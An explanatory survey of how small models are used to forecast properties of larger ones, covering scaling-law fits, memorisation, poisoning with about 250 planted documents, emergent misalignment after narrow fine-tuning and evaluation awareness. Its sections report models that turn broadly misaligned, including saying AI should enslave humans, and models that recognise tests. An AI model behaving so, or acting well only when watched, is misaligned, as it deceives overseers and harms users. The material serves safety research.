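Developers already use small models to predict a larger model's loss. Before committing to a large run, they train a series of small models, fit a formula to the losses and extend it to the planned size. Safety researchers would like to do the same for other properties, such as which texts a model will memorise, how easily an attacker could corrupt it, or when it will acquire a dangerous ability.

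### The loss formula

Most researchers use the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues popularised in 2022:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss at the end of training, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and text because nobody can predict every next word. A/N^a is the extra loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss due to limited text. The exponents a and b determine how fast these two terms shrink as N and D grow. If a is 1/3, for example, halving the size term takes eight times as many parameters.

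A fit has to estimate five unknowns (E, A, B, a and b), and it can only do this if the models differ in the right ways. All of Pythia's finished models trained on 300 billion tokens, so B/D^b is the same number for each of them and a fit cannot separate it from E. Olmicro has the opposite problem. In pretraining, D is always 2,000 times N, so the formula becomes

L = E + A/N^a + B/(2000N)^b

Both terms now fall together as N grows, and many combinations of values fit the losses about equally well, so neither suite can show how much of a larger model's advantage comes from its size and how much from the amount of training text. To separate the two, a developer has to train each of several model sizes on several amounts of text. Unplanned differences between models make the fit worse, because a new tokenizer changes what a token is and a new dataset changes E.

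The formula also shows how to divide a compute budget between N and D. Training takes about C = 6ND operations, and for a fixed C, loss is lowest when N grows in proportion to C^(b/(a+b)) and D in proportion to C^(a/(a+b)). If a and b are equal, the number of parameters and the amount of text should each grow tenfold when compute grows a hundredfold.

The two founding studies, both based on private runs, disagreed on this point. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that parameters should grow much faster than text, while Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow at the same rate. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) recounts that developers trained early language models on too little text as a result. Porian and colleagues later traced the conflict to details that matter most in small models, such as whether to count embedding parameters, how long to warm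 up the learning rate, and whether to tune the settings separately at each size.

### How reliable small-scale fits are

Lourie and colleagues, from Meta and New York University, investigated why other researchers had found scaling laws unreliable in models below about 100 million parameters. They fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models of up to 268 million, trying many combinations of hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) at each size. The number of combinations they tried affected the laws' reliability more than anything else.

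| Combinations tried at each size | Resulting scaling law |
|---|---|
| 4 | Not visible |
| 16 | Too noisy to estimate |
| 64 | Visible, but weak at predicting larger models |
| 256 | Accurate |

Small models need this much searching because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Other choices mattered less, although lowering the learning rate at the end of each run cut the squared error on the largest models by 98%. That is another reason to prefer finished runs to mid-run checkpoints.

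This is a problem for open suites, which usually have only one combination of settings per size. If the smallest models are further from their best possible loss than the largest, the trend across the suite will look steeper than it would if every model were well tuned. Pythia may have this bias, since its developers accepted unusual batch sizes for the small models to keep the suite uniform. A uniform recipe is good for comparing mechanisms across sizes, but a forecaster may prefer one tuned separately for each size.

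Even good tuning doesn't make long extrapolations safe. Lourie and colleagues made several independent fits, each using 128 runs at each of four sizes. The fits agreed near the data but diverged further from it because their estimates of E varied widely. The team then compared two ways of arranging a transformer's layers, pre-norm and post-norm. When each design had its own E, post-norm appeared to overtake pre-norm at sizes larger than any they had trained. When both shared one E, pre-norm stayed ahead. They recommend pre-norm because it did better at the sizes they measured and was easier to tune.

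*ScAn-Bench* (2026) compares forecasting methods on a common test. Its developers trained more than 1,000 language models of 16 million to 1 billion parameters, then built a program that estimates the result of a training run from its settings. Estimating 100 runs takes 17 seconds on an ordinary processor, while training them would take about 3,500 hours on a graphics processor. They did the same for models that match images with text. Each forecasting method could use only low-compute runs and had to predict the result at 20 times the compute of the largest run allowed.

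No combination of methods for choosing runs and extending the trend was best for both kinds of model. A method that concentrates runs on the most promising settings found good models early but poorly predicted the best model size for a larger budget. The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues predicted the best size well for language models but failed for the image models, where compute is not close to 6ND. A simple power law worked for both. These results depend on how well the program imitates real training, though its ranking of language-model runs correlated at 0.95 with the true ranking. Twenty times the compute is also a modest extrapolation, since it corresponds to a model about 4.5 times as large if parameters and text grow by the same factor.

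### From loss to benchmark scores

Loss is easier to forecast than performance on a task. Ai2 used Olmicro to test a forecast of task performance. It fitted a trend to the scores of the four smaller models, assuming that each doubling in size adds the same number of points. The trend's prediction was within 0.3 points of the 2.7B model's average on OlmoBaseEval, a collection of tests that includes mathematics, coding and reading comprehension.

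Ai2 reports averages of 27.4 for the 275M model and 56.5 for the 2.7B model, a gain of 29.1 points over about 3.3 doublings, or nearly 9 points per doubling. At that rate, the step from 1.4B to 2.7B, which is just under one doubling, should add roughly 8 points, and the forecast's error was about 4% of that gain. This is a good result, but the extrapolation was short. The trend cannot continue for long, because at the same rate the average would reach 100 at about 80 billion parameters.

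The forecast also does not isolate the effect of size. Each doubling in size came with about twice as much pretraining text, so the trend describes what happens when Ai2 uses roughly four times as much compute according to its own recipe. It does not predict the score of a 2.7B model trained on the same amount of text as the 1.4B model. An average can also be easier to predict than the one particular ability a safety researcher usually cares about, because a forecast that is too high for coding and too low for reading may still give the right average.

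Developers often need to know only which of two options will be better at full size. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether small runs can be used to identify the better training dataset. Its suite has 1,050 models, covering 25 datasets, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three seeds. Most of the repeat runs at smaller sizes stopped after a quarter of training, while every full run used 100 tokens per parameter. The project took about 820,000 hours on H100 GPUs, far more than most university groups could afford.

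For each pair of datasets, the team checked whether the one that did better in a small model also did better at 1 billion parameters, averaged over ten multiple-choice tests. Results from 150-million-parameter models predicted the better dataset in about 80% of pairs. The 25 datasets form 300 pairs, so about 240 predictions were correct, compared with 150 expected from guessing. The small runs used about 2% of the compute of the 1B runs. Some of the errors probably matter little, because a wrong choice between two nearly tied datasets counts as much as any other, and repeated 1B runs on the same dataset had a standard deviation as high as 2 percentage points.

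The team also tried eight methods that fit a trend across several sizes. A typical one first predicts loss from compute, then converts loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = q + p/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀)))

Here q is the score at chance, p is the possible gain above it, L₀ is the loss at the steepest part of the curve, and k is negative so that accuracy rises as loss falls. None of the eight trend methods beat simply ranking the datasets at one small size for the same compute. This is surprising, because only a trend across sizes can predict that one dataset will overtake another in larger models. Magnusson and colleagues often saw trends cross, but found it hard to distinguish real crossings from noise. They also set the hyperparameters by a general rule rather than searching at each size, and the results of Lourie and colleagues suggest that this may have given the trend methods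 poor data.

The reliability of these predictions varied greatly from test to test. For ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, small models predicted the better dataset using a hundred-thousandth of the target compute. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, nothing did better than guessing except partly trained versions of the 1B models themselves. A group that wants to test a new data filter for safety would therefore first have to show that small models can predict results on its chosen safety test, as they can on ARC Easy.

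Lourie and colleagues also warn that loss is a reliable guide to ability only when comparing models trained on the same text. Such models have similar abilities when their loss is equal, even if they differ in size or architecture. A lower loss on filtered data would therefore not show that a model trained on it is more capable or safer, so researchers have to measure the ability itself.

### Which texts a large model will memorise

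A model's behaviour on individual texts is harder to forecast than its average behaviour. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) considered a developer whose training data includes a few texts that a model should not memorise, such as personal records. They asked whether a model trained with less compute could predict which sequences Pythia 12B would memorise. As in the Pythia paper, they counted a sequence as memorised if the model reproduced 32 tokens of it exactly.

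The study measured precision and recall. Precision is the share of the cheaper model's memorised sequences that the 12B model also memorised. Recall is the share of the 12B model's memorised sequences that the cheaper model had already memorised. The developer in this example needs high recall, because a false alarm wastes a cheap run, but a missed sequence can lead to an expensive model that leaks the text.

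The table compares smaller, fully trained models with partly trained versions of the 12B model. The compute figures are based on model size and the share of training completed.

| Predictor | Cost, as a share of the full 12B run | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished 70M | 0.6% | 95.6% | 19.7% |
| Finished 1.4B | 12% | 92.6% | 55.4% |
| 12B, partly trained | 16% | 91.8% | 50.0% |
| Finished 2.8B | 23% | 90.9% | 65.8% |
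| 12B, partly trained | 30% | 91.5% | 57.5% |
| Finished 6.9B | 58% | 88.4% | 79.5% |
| 12B, partly trained | 58% | 91.1% | 71.1% |
| 12B, partly trained | 86% | 94.3% | 91.6% |

Precision is high throughout, so the large model will almost certainly memorise any text that a small model has memorised. Recall is much lower. A fully trained 1.4B model misses 45% of what the 12B model will memorise, so a developer cannot rule out memorisation in the larger model just because the smaller one fails to reproduce a text.

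In this study's corrected results, the finished 1.4B model has higher recall than the first 12B checkpoint and takes less compute. These results do not support the common claim that early checkpoints of the large model predict better than smaller finished models. An earlier draft reported much higher recall for the checkpoints because of an error in the analysis code. Partly trained large models did better only when the compute budget was below about 1% of the full run. Between 1% and 10%, model size made no difference for a given budget, and above 10% the smallest model that could use the budget did best. In *Position*, Biderman and colleagues still repeat the claim about checkpoints, although they also describe forecasting individual texts as an open problem.

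Checkpoints also cannot help with text that comes later in training. They were compared only on the first 23 million sequences, which the earliest checkpoint had already been trained on. The team suggested that developers put sensitive texts at the start of training, so that an early checkpoint could reveal a problem in time to stop the run.

A less strict measure might give earlier warning. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) follows memorised sequences through Pythia's training token by token. By step 10,000, or 7% of training, the model could produce more than 80% of their tokens, although far fewer sequences met the 32-token standard. However, it could also produce tokens from the comparison sequences at more than half that rate, so a forecast based on partial reproduction would produce many false alarms.

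### Poisoned documents

Forecasts can also go wrong because researchers extrapolate the wrong quantity. In a poisoning attack, someone plants documents in the training data to give the model a hidden unwanted behaviour. Earlier studies assumed the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data. If a successful attack always required the same percentage, large models would be hard to poison, because they train on so much text.

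For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents had a similar effect on all of them, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Someone who had studied only the smallest model and assumed that poisoning takes a constant percentage of the training data would have expected the largest to need more than 5,000 documents.

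The study shows the value of planned comparisons across sizes, because testing a single model could not have shown which quantity stays constant. An existing suite would not have been enough, since each size had to be trained on the poisoned documents. The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning. A constant is easy to extrapolate, but the experiments stop at 13 billion parameters, and a defence that works better in larger models could change the number.

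### Interpretability measures

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) tested whether measures of a model's interpretability follow predictable trends in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. The company Guide Labs built Steerling-8B, a model that generates text by filling in masked words and makes most of each prediction through a "concept module". The module contains more than 33,000 concepts with labels written by humans or machines, and others without labels. The researchers fitted the trends to smaller versions of the model covering three orders of magnitude in compute, then extended them to the 8B model.

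The five-part loss formula predicted a loss of 2.61 for the 8B model, and the actual loss was 2.72. A simple power law without E predicted about 2.25, an error more than four times as large. The small models distorted the trend because the concept module made up about 89% of the parameters in a 10M model but only 4% in the 8B model.

The team forecast four interpretability measures in two ways, first from compute alone and then from parameters and tokens separately.

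| Measure | Forecast from compute | Forecast from parameters and tokens | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in detecting concepts (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap between labelled and unlabelled concepts (lower is better) | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Share of predictions due to the concept module (0 to 1) | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Match between concepts and their labels (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

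Madsen and colleagues describe three of the four as close and the overlap as better than expected, but the latter is true only of the forecast from compute. The second method fitted the small models considerably better but predicted far less overlap than the 8B model had. A close fit to small models was therefore poor evidence of an accurate forecast. The overlap also changed during the run, reaching about 2.7 at one point, so the size of the error depends on when the team measured the overlap.

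Some of the close results are less impressive than they look, because a measure with a fixed maximum has little room to vary. The forecast from compute implied that an average of 8.5% of each prediction would bypass the concept module, but the actual figure was 12.4%, about 46% higher. The part that bypasses the module may matter most to someone who wants to monitor a model through its concepts.

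Madsen and colleagues could forecast the final loss fairly well, but the full-scale run had problems that the small tests had missed. The team had chosen its schedule for masking words after it did slightly better in a small-scale comparison. In the full-scale run, the schedule masked too much, and the MMLU score peaked around the middle of pretraining and then lost about a quarter of its value. The overlap between labelled and unlabelled concepts also rose late in training, which the small tests had not shown.

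### The dispute over abrupt emergence

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google and elsewhere described "emergent abilities", which are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. On some tasks, scores stayed near chance over a wide range of sizes and then rose sharply. If dangerous abilities appear in this way, researchers will not be able to predict them from trends in small models.

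Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the choice of metric. Suppose a task has a ten-token answer and counts as solved only if every token is right. The table shows five invented models whose errors on different tokens are independent.

| Model | Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 60% | 0.6% |
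| 3 | 70% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 90% | 34.9% |

The models improve steadily on each token, but the score for whole answers stays close to zero and then climbs. A small test exaggerates the effect. On 100 questions, the first model would almost certainly score zero, and the second probably would too. Multiple-choice tests can also hide progress, because the probability of the right answer may rise for a long time while a wrong answer remains slightly more probable, and the score changes only when the right answer overtakes it.

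*DataDecide* contains good evidence for this explanation. On two coding tests, the accuracy of small models was almost useless for choosing between datasets, but the probability they gave to correct answers predicted which dataset would lead to higher accuracy at 1 billion parameters for about 80% of pairs. On two mathematics tests, the same measure predicted the larger models' probabilities of correct answers for more than 80% of pairs, but not their accuracy. Magnusson and colleagues could therefore forecast steady progress in mathematics, but not when it would produce correct solutions.

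Memorisation is a mixed case. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues call it "emergent memorisation" when a large model memorises texts that smaller ones show no sign of memorising. They count a text as memorised only if the model reproduces 32 tokens exactly, which is even stricter than the ten-token example. The gradual progress described in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* suggests that part of the jump between smaller and larger models comes from this criterion.

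Other cases are harder to explain as effects of scoring. The formation of induction heads left a bump in the loss curve, even though loss is a continuous measure. This shows that abrupt change is possible during training, but not that abilities appear abruptly as models get larger. Du and colleagues (2024) found that on some tasks models stayed at chance until their pretraining loss fell below a certain level, even with continuous metrics. Lourie and colleagues conclude from this and later work that a better metric removes only some of the irregularity. An earlier study by Lourie's group found that as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably.

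Some trends also change direction. On certain tasks, larger models do worse than smaller ones, and on others performance falls and then recovers as size increases. A strict metric that hides steady improvement would not produce either pattern. These cases may be worse for forecasters than a sudden jump, because the small models show a clear trend in the wrong direction.

A smooth average can also hide real jumps. Biderman and colleagues describe work by Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) in which the overall loss fell smoothly while particular skills improved suddenly. The jumps became visible only when the researchers separated the loss by type of example. Chance matters too, because runs close to a threshold can fall into distinct groups depending on the seed. If only some runs acquire an ability at a given size, a suite with one run per size may show a jump whose position depends partly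 on chance, while an average over many runs would rise gradually.

The size at which an ability appears also depends on the training recipe, so a threshold such as "10 billion parameters" does not apply across recipes. Ai2 found that its 275M Olmicro model answers multiple-choice questions well above chance, while Pythia 12B, more than 40 times as large, scores around chance on MMLU. Within a suite whose models train on the same text, loss is probably a better basis for comparison than size, because it reflects both size and how much text the model has learned from.

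A jump that comes entirely from the metric can still matter in practice. A cyberattack that requires ten correct steps fails if one of them is wrong, so the strict score measures the danger. Progress on single steps can give earlier warning, but a forecaster still has to convert it into a probability of completing the whole attack. The calculation in the table assumes independent errors, but real models may repeat a mistake or notice and correct it. Researchers can check the conversion only with models that sometimes complete the whole task, and the smaller models in a suite may never do so.

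## Safety studies on model families released without training histories

Many behaviours that concern safety researchers appear only in models that can hold a conversation, reason through a problem or use tools. Pythia and Olmicro consist of small base models, which do these things badly or not at all. Much safety research therefore uses families such as Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, which include finished assistants at several sizes but are released without their training data or checkpoints from during training.

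*Trilemma* (2026) examines how AI agents that act for different employees choose between honesty, confidentiality and completing their task. Seven open-weight models each ran the main scenario ten times with five agents per run. A judge model checked the transcripts for remarks about being tested and flagged 140 of the 350 agents. The study could hardly have used Pythia, because a base model that cannot stay in a role for a whole exchange would give the judge nothing useful to assess.

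With the final weights of models in several sizes, researchers can fine-tune each model in the same way and compare the results. But they usually can't tell whether the models had the same training data and post-training, or which ones the developer distilled.

### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a coding request with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaw. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some answers said AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o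 gave no misaligned answers. The newer GPT-4.1 gave them about 50% of the time after the same kind of training.

Two controls suggest that insecure code alone is not enough to cause broad misalignment. Models trained on secure code did not develop it, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues suspect that the apparent intent behind the answers matters more than their content.

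But the 20% figure comes from only eight questions, and GPT-4o judged each answer. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the team picked these eight because they showed interesting behaviour, and that the rate on 48 questions chosen in advance was 6%.

Betley and colleagues also ran the experiment on a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and their difficulties show why safety researchers prefer assistants. After fine-tuning, the model answered every question with code, so the team rewrote the questions as parts of a web application. In that format, the base model gave misaligned answers more often than the assistant version did, so post-training is not necessary for the misalignment. But the team warns against relying on the exact rates, because a malicious line of code can be read either as the model doing what it was trained to do or as misalignment.

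Researchers who fine-tune a model themselves can save checkpoints and follow emergent misalignment as it develops, even if the model's family was released without any checkpoints. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they misbehaved elsewhere. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40, when its alignment was still no worse than that of a control trained on secure code. In five of the seven runs with emergent misalignment, stopping early avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of the task performance.

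Betley and colleagues, unlike Schreiber and Goldstein, had doubted that early stopping would help, because checkpoints of the Qwen2.5-Coder-32B assistant kept improving at the task while misalignment grew. Part of the disagreement may come from the definition of a safe checkpoint. Schreiber and Goldstein call a checkpoint safe if they find no significant difference from the control, but 720 sampled answers could be too few to reveal a small rise in misalignment.

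### Emergent misalignment and model size

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) extended the work to small models in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. A model organism is a model that researchers train to show an unwanted behaviour so they can study it. The team fine-tuned Qwen, Gemma and Llama chat models of 0.5B to 32B parameters on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports. Betley and colleagues report that the misalignment rate reached 40% and rose with model size except in the Gemma family.

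Chua and colleagues (2025) trained two Qwen3 models on harmful medical advice. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the 32B model then gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time and the 8B model between 0% and 9%. Qwen3-32B showed no emergent misalignment after training on insecure code.

Schreiber and Goldstein covered a much wider range, with 12 open-weight models from 4B to 671B parameters. They trained one version of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, with two seeds, and compared the two versions on a ten-point alignment scale. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671B) and Qwen3-235B showed a significant gap with both seeds. The correlation between size and gap was 0.67 for code, with GPT-4o included at an estimated 200B parameters, and 0.90 for reckless medical advice. Models above 200B account for most of the trend in the code experiment. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent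 Misalignment* (2026) adds some support, since insecure code also reduced alignment in Qwen3-235B and the larger Qwen3.5-397B.

The contrary evidence comes from Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, who fine-tuned eight open-weight models of 4B to 70B parameters on 13 datasets with a single procedure. They tested eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), on 3,202 items, and left out items from the same domain as the fine-tuning data. For each behaviour they calculated

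shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

For example, a rise from 20% to 60% gives 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, or half of the possible increase. Across the eight models, the average shift had no clear relationship with size. Ministral 3 14B had the largest average shift (0.565), compared with 0.306 for Llama 3.3 70B. The table shows the two pairs in which both models come from the same generation of a family.

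| | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift | 0.217 | 0.220 | 0.236 | 0.197 |
| Deception | 0.583 | 0.587 | 0.408 | 0.334 |
| Sycophancy | 0.005 | 0.116 | 0.223 | 0.173 |
| Change in coherent answers (percentage points) | −16.7 | −14.2 | −26.5 | −12.9 |
| Change in general ability (percentage points) | −5.9 | +1.3 | +1.0 | +0.6 |

The Qwen pair has the same sizes that Chua and colleagues compared, but here the smaller model changed slightly more. Averaging over 13 datasets may hide a large difference on medical advice. The 8B model also lost far more coherence, and since the test excludes incoherent answers, its score is based on a smaller and possibly unrepresentative set. The Gemma models have almost equal averages but differ on sycophancy, so two sizes can have similar scores on one measure and still behave differently.

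These results fit a threshold at very large sizes better than a steady rise with size. Domingues and colleagues tested no models above 70B, and Schreiber and Goldstein found little consistent effect of insecure code below 200B. Turner and colleagues found a rise below 32B, but their training data produces misalignment more readily. Domingues and colleagues also trained each model only once per dataset, so the small differences they found between sizes could be due to chance.

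The form of the fine-tuning data also affects the rate of misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) changed the format of the examples but not their content, for instance by turning medical advice into code, and misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but that this was largely due to a difference in answer length. When the lengths were matched, models could become misaligned and realigned repeatedly.

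A model's state before fine-tuning also affects how it responds. Li and colleagues used the original model's internal activity to measure how similar each test question was to the fine-tuning data. The less similar the question, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answers were, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also predicted alignment scores from activity before fine-tuning, even in the pretrained model. Two model sizes trained on different text may therefore respond differently to the same fine-tuning. Li and colleagues needed only weights for their measurements, but one of their models was Ai2's Olmo 3.1 32B, and a researcher could look for the origin of such differences in the training data Ai2 has published.

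### Gemma Scope 2

Researchers who study the internal workings of these models often depend on tools that take substantial resources to build. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2*, released on 19 December 2025, provides such tools for the base and chat versions of all five sizes of Gemma 3 (270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B). Building them involved about 110 petabytes of stored data and more than a trillion trained parameters. The technical paper, also titled *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), describes four main kinds of tool.

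| Tool | What it does | Gemma 3 sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Splits the activity at one point in a layer into features | All five |
| Transcoder | Imitates the computation of one feed-forward layer, using sparse features | All five |
| Crosscoder | Finds features spread over four chosen layers | All five |
| Cross-layer transcoder | Imitates the feed-forward layers of the whole model with shared features | 270M and 1B |

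A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild the model's activity from as few features as possible. In the basic form, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

where x is the model's activity, x̂ is the reconstruction, and λ sets the price of using another feature. Gemma Scope 2 uses a variant that penalises departures from a target number of active features, such as 10 or 100. A transcoder differs in that it predicts a layer's output from its input, so it describes what the layer does and not just what its activity contains.

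Google DeepMind covered the 27B model because some behaviours appear only at larger sizes. But cross-layer transcoders, which are meant to trace computations through many layers, exist only for the two smallest models. A researcher tracing a jailbreak through the 27B model has to combine results from single-layer tools and the four-layer crosscoder. Comparisons between sizes also need care, because every size has autoencoders with the same numbers of features, such as 16,000 or 256,000, although larger models have more internal activity to describe.

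*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), a study built on the collection, tests whether feature labels still fit when a text changes language, script or wording. There are too many features to label by hand, so another language model usually writes the labels. The study's main model is Gemma 3 27B, and the breakdown of results held when the team repeated the core analyses at 1B and 12B. If a "fraud" label is accurate only for English, a safety monitor that watches that feature could miss a fraudulent message in another language.

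*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) also uses Gemma Scope 2 and argues that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". If so, transcoders often add less than the resources they require would suggest.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) used features to study emergent misalignment in the older Gemma 2. Suppressing one feature of the 9B model cut misaligned answers from 27.5% to 5% after fine-tuning on medical data, and from 18.8% to 6.7% after fine-tuning on security data. The feature's automatic label was "Collective Mobilization Rhetoric", so someone searching the labels for a cause of bad medical advice would probably have overlooked it.

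### Evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a safety test could behave well during the test and badly afterwards. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary et al., 2025) looked for it in 15 models from the Gemma 3, Phi-3, Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS families, ranging from 0.27B to 70B parameters.

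They used 203 pairs of prompts that contrast a test with ordinary use. At each layer, they averaged the model's activity over each kind of prompt and took the difference between the averages as a direction. They then measured how far the model's activity on 400 other prompts pointed in that direction. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a random prompt of one kind ranks above a random prompt of the other. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

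Chaudhary and colleagues plotted the distance from 0.5 against size, using the best layer of each model, and concluded that evaluation awareness follows a power law. They propose using this law to forecast deceptive behaviour in larger models, but the paper gives neither the exponent nor a measure of fit, so readers cannot use the law to make numerical forecasts. The 27B Gemma model did not follow its family's trend. The researchers also left Qwen out of the main analysis because they suspected it had been trained on the test material. Qwen's scores did not rise with size either, so excluding it removed evidence against the law.

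In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) repeated the method with more model sizes per family and also asked each model directly whether a prompt came from an evaluation or real use.

| Model | Best probe score | Accuracy when asked directly |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 49.2% |
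| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 50.7% |

The scores rise and fall in Qwen and decline steadily in Gemma. With 200 prompts of each kind, sampling error is roughly 0.025, so the decline in Gemma is far too large to be chance, and the drop between the 3B and 7B Qwen models probably is too. Manek also ran two contamination checks and found no sign that Qwen had memorised the test, which weakens the case for excluding Qwen.

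This is strong evidence against a law that holds for all families, but it does not rule out the trend within the original sample. The two studies share only Qwen 2.5. Manek used Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, while Chaudhary and colleagues used Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1. Both studies also report the score from each model's best layer, which gives deeper models more chances at a high score.

It is also doubtful whether the probe measures awareness in the sense that matters for safety. It shows that a model's activity differs between two kinds of text, but that difference may come from their subject or style. The Qwen models with the highest probe scores did no better than chance when asked directly. In both Qwen and Gemma, the best layer tended to be late in small models and earlier in large ones, so a probe fixed at one relative depth could find a trend across model sizes that comes only from this shift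 in the best layer's position.

### How a model organism's training affects what researchers find

Interpretability researchers often test their tools on model organisms because they already know what the tool should find. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) tested how much the results depend on how the organism was trained. The study gave OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts.

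They instilled each quirk in seven ways. Six added it to a finished model through example chats, synthetic documents or preference training, each with or without unrelated data mixed in. For the seventh, they worked the quirk into OLMo 2's preference data and reran the preference-training stage of Ai2's post-training. This came closer to how a model might acquire a habit naturally, and it was possible only because Ai2 had published the data.

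The team adjusted the training so that, with a few exceptions, models given the same quirk showed it about equally often, within 6 percentage points. The tools' success still varied widely, and the ranking of training methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the base model. Repeating the cake experiment with the data in a different order made little difference, so chance in training is unlikely to explain these differences. The seventh method often produced the quirks that were hardest to detect.

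Distillation had an even larger effect. The team trained 96 student models on the outputs of either the quirky models or models instructed to show the quirk. One of the tools was an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. It identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models but only 16.3% of the time in their students, even though the students showed the quirk about as often. The students may lack the stylistic oddities of the artificial training data, which could have made the quirks easy to find in the directly trained models.

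This result matters for comparisons between model sizes. If a developer trained a 27B model on text and distilled a 1B model from it, a tool might reveal a habit in the larger model and miss it in the smaller one because of distillation alone. But the size of the effect could be quite different in that case, because Szablewski and colleagues trained their student models on written answers from a teacher in another family, while a developer may use the teacher's full probabilities within one family. The experiments also cover only 1B models and harmless quirks.

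### Separating size from the rest of the recipe

In Schreiber and Goldstein's data, DeepSeek-V3.1 and its base version, both with 671B parameters, had average alignment gaps of 3.74 and 1.82 points respectively after training on insecure code. Post-training seems to have widened the gap by 1.9 points, which is more than the whole gap of about 1.1 points in Qwen3-235B. Betley and colleagues found the opposite in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, where the base version was more misaligned. If post-training can have effects this large and inconsistent, a trend across models with different post-training is weak evidence about the effect of size.

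Fine-tuning settings can also create a false size effect. Domingues and colleagues used the same learning rate for every model, which may have trained some sizes more strongly than others. Schreiber and Goldstein set a separate rate for each model by a general rule, so their models differ in learning rate as well as size. Differences in architecture can do the same. Qwen3.8 27B barely changed in Domingues and colleagues' tests. Their method trains small added matrices instead of the full weights, and it reached the attention components in only 16 of the model's 64 layers, which may explain the small change.

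Researchers can fix some of this with the weights they have. They can train each size until it performs the narrow task equally well, much as Szablewski and colleagues matched the strength of the quirks they studied, and repeat each run with several seeds. They should also compare models of the same size with different training histories. If these differ as much as a small and a large model do, training history could explain the trend without any effect of size.

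Differences in pretraining are harder to remove, and researchers need a suite to do it. A group could post-train all five Olmicro base models with one recipe, using OLMo 3's public data, and then fine-tune each on bad medical advice. Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in models as small as 0.5B, so the effect may be measurable in Olmicro's range of 275M to 2.7B. Comparing checkpoints could help show how much of any trend comes from the larger models' extra training text. But finding no trend across these sizes would reveal little about a threshold near 200B, and no suite with a controlled recipe comes close to that size.

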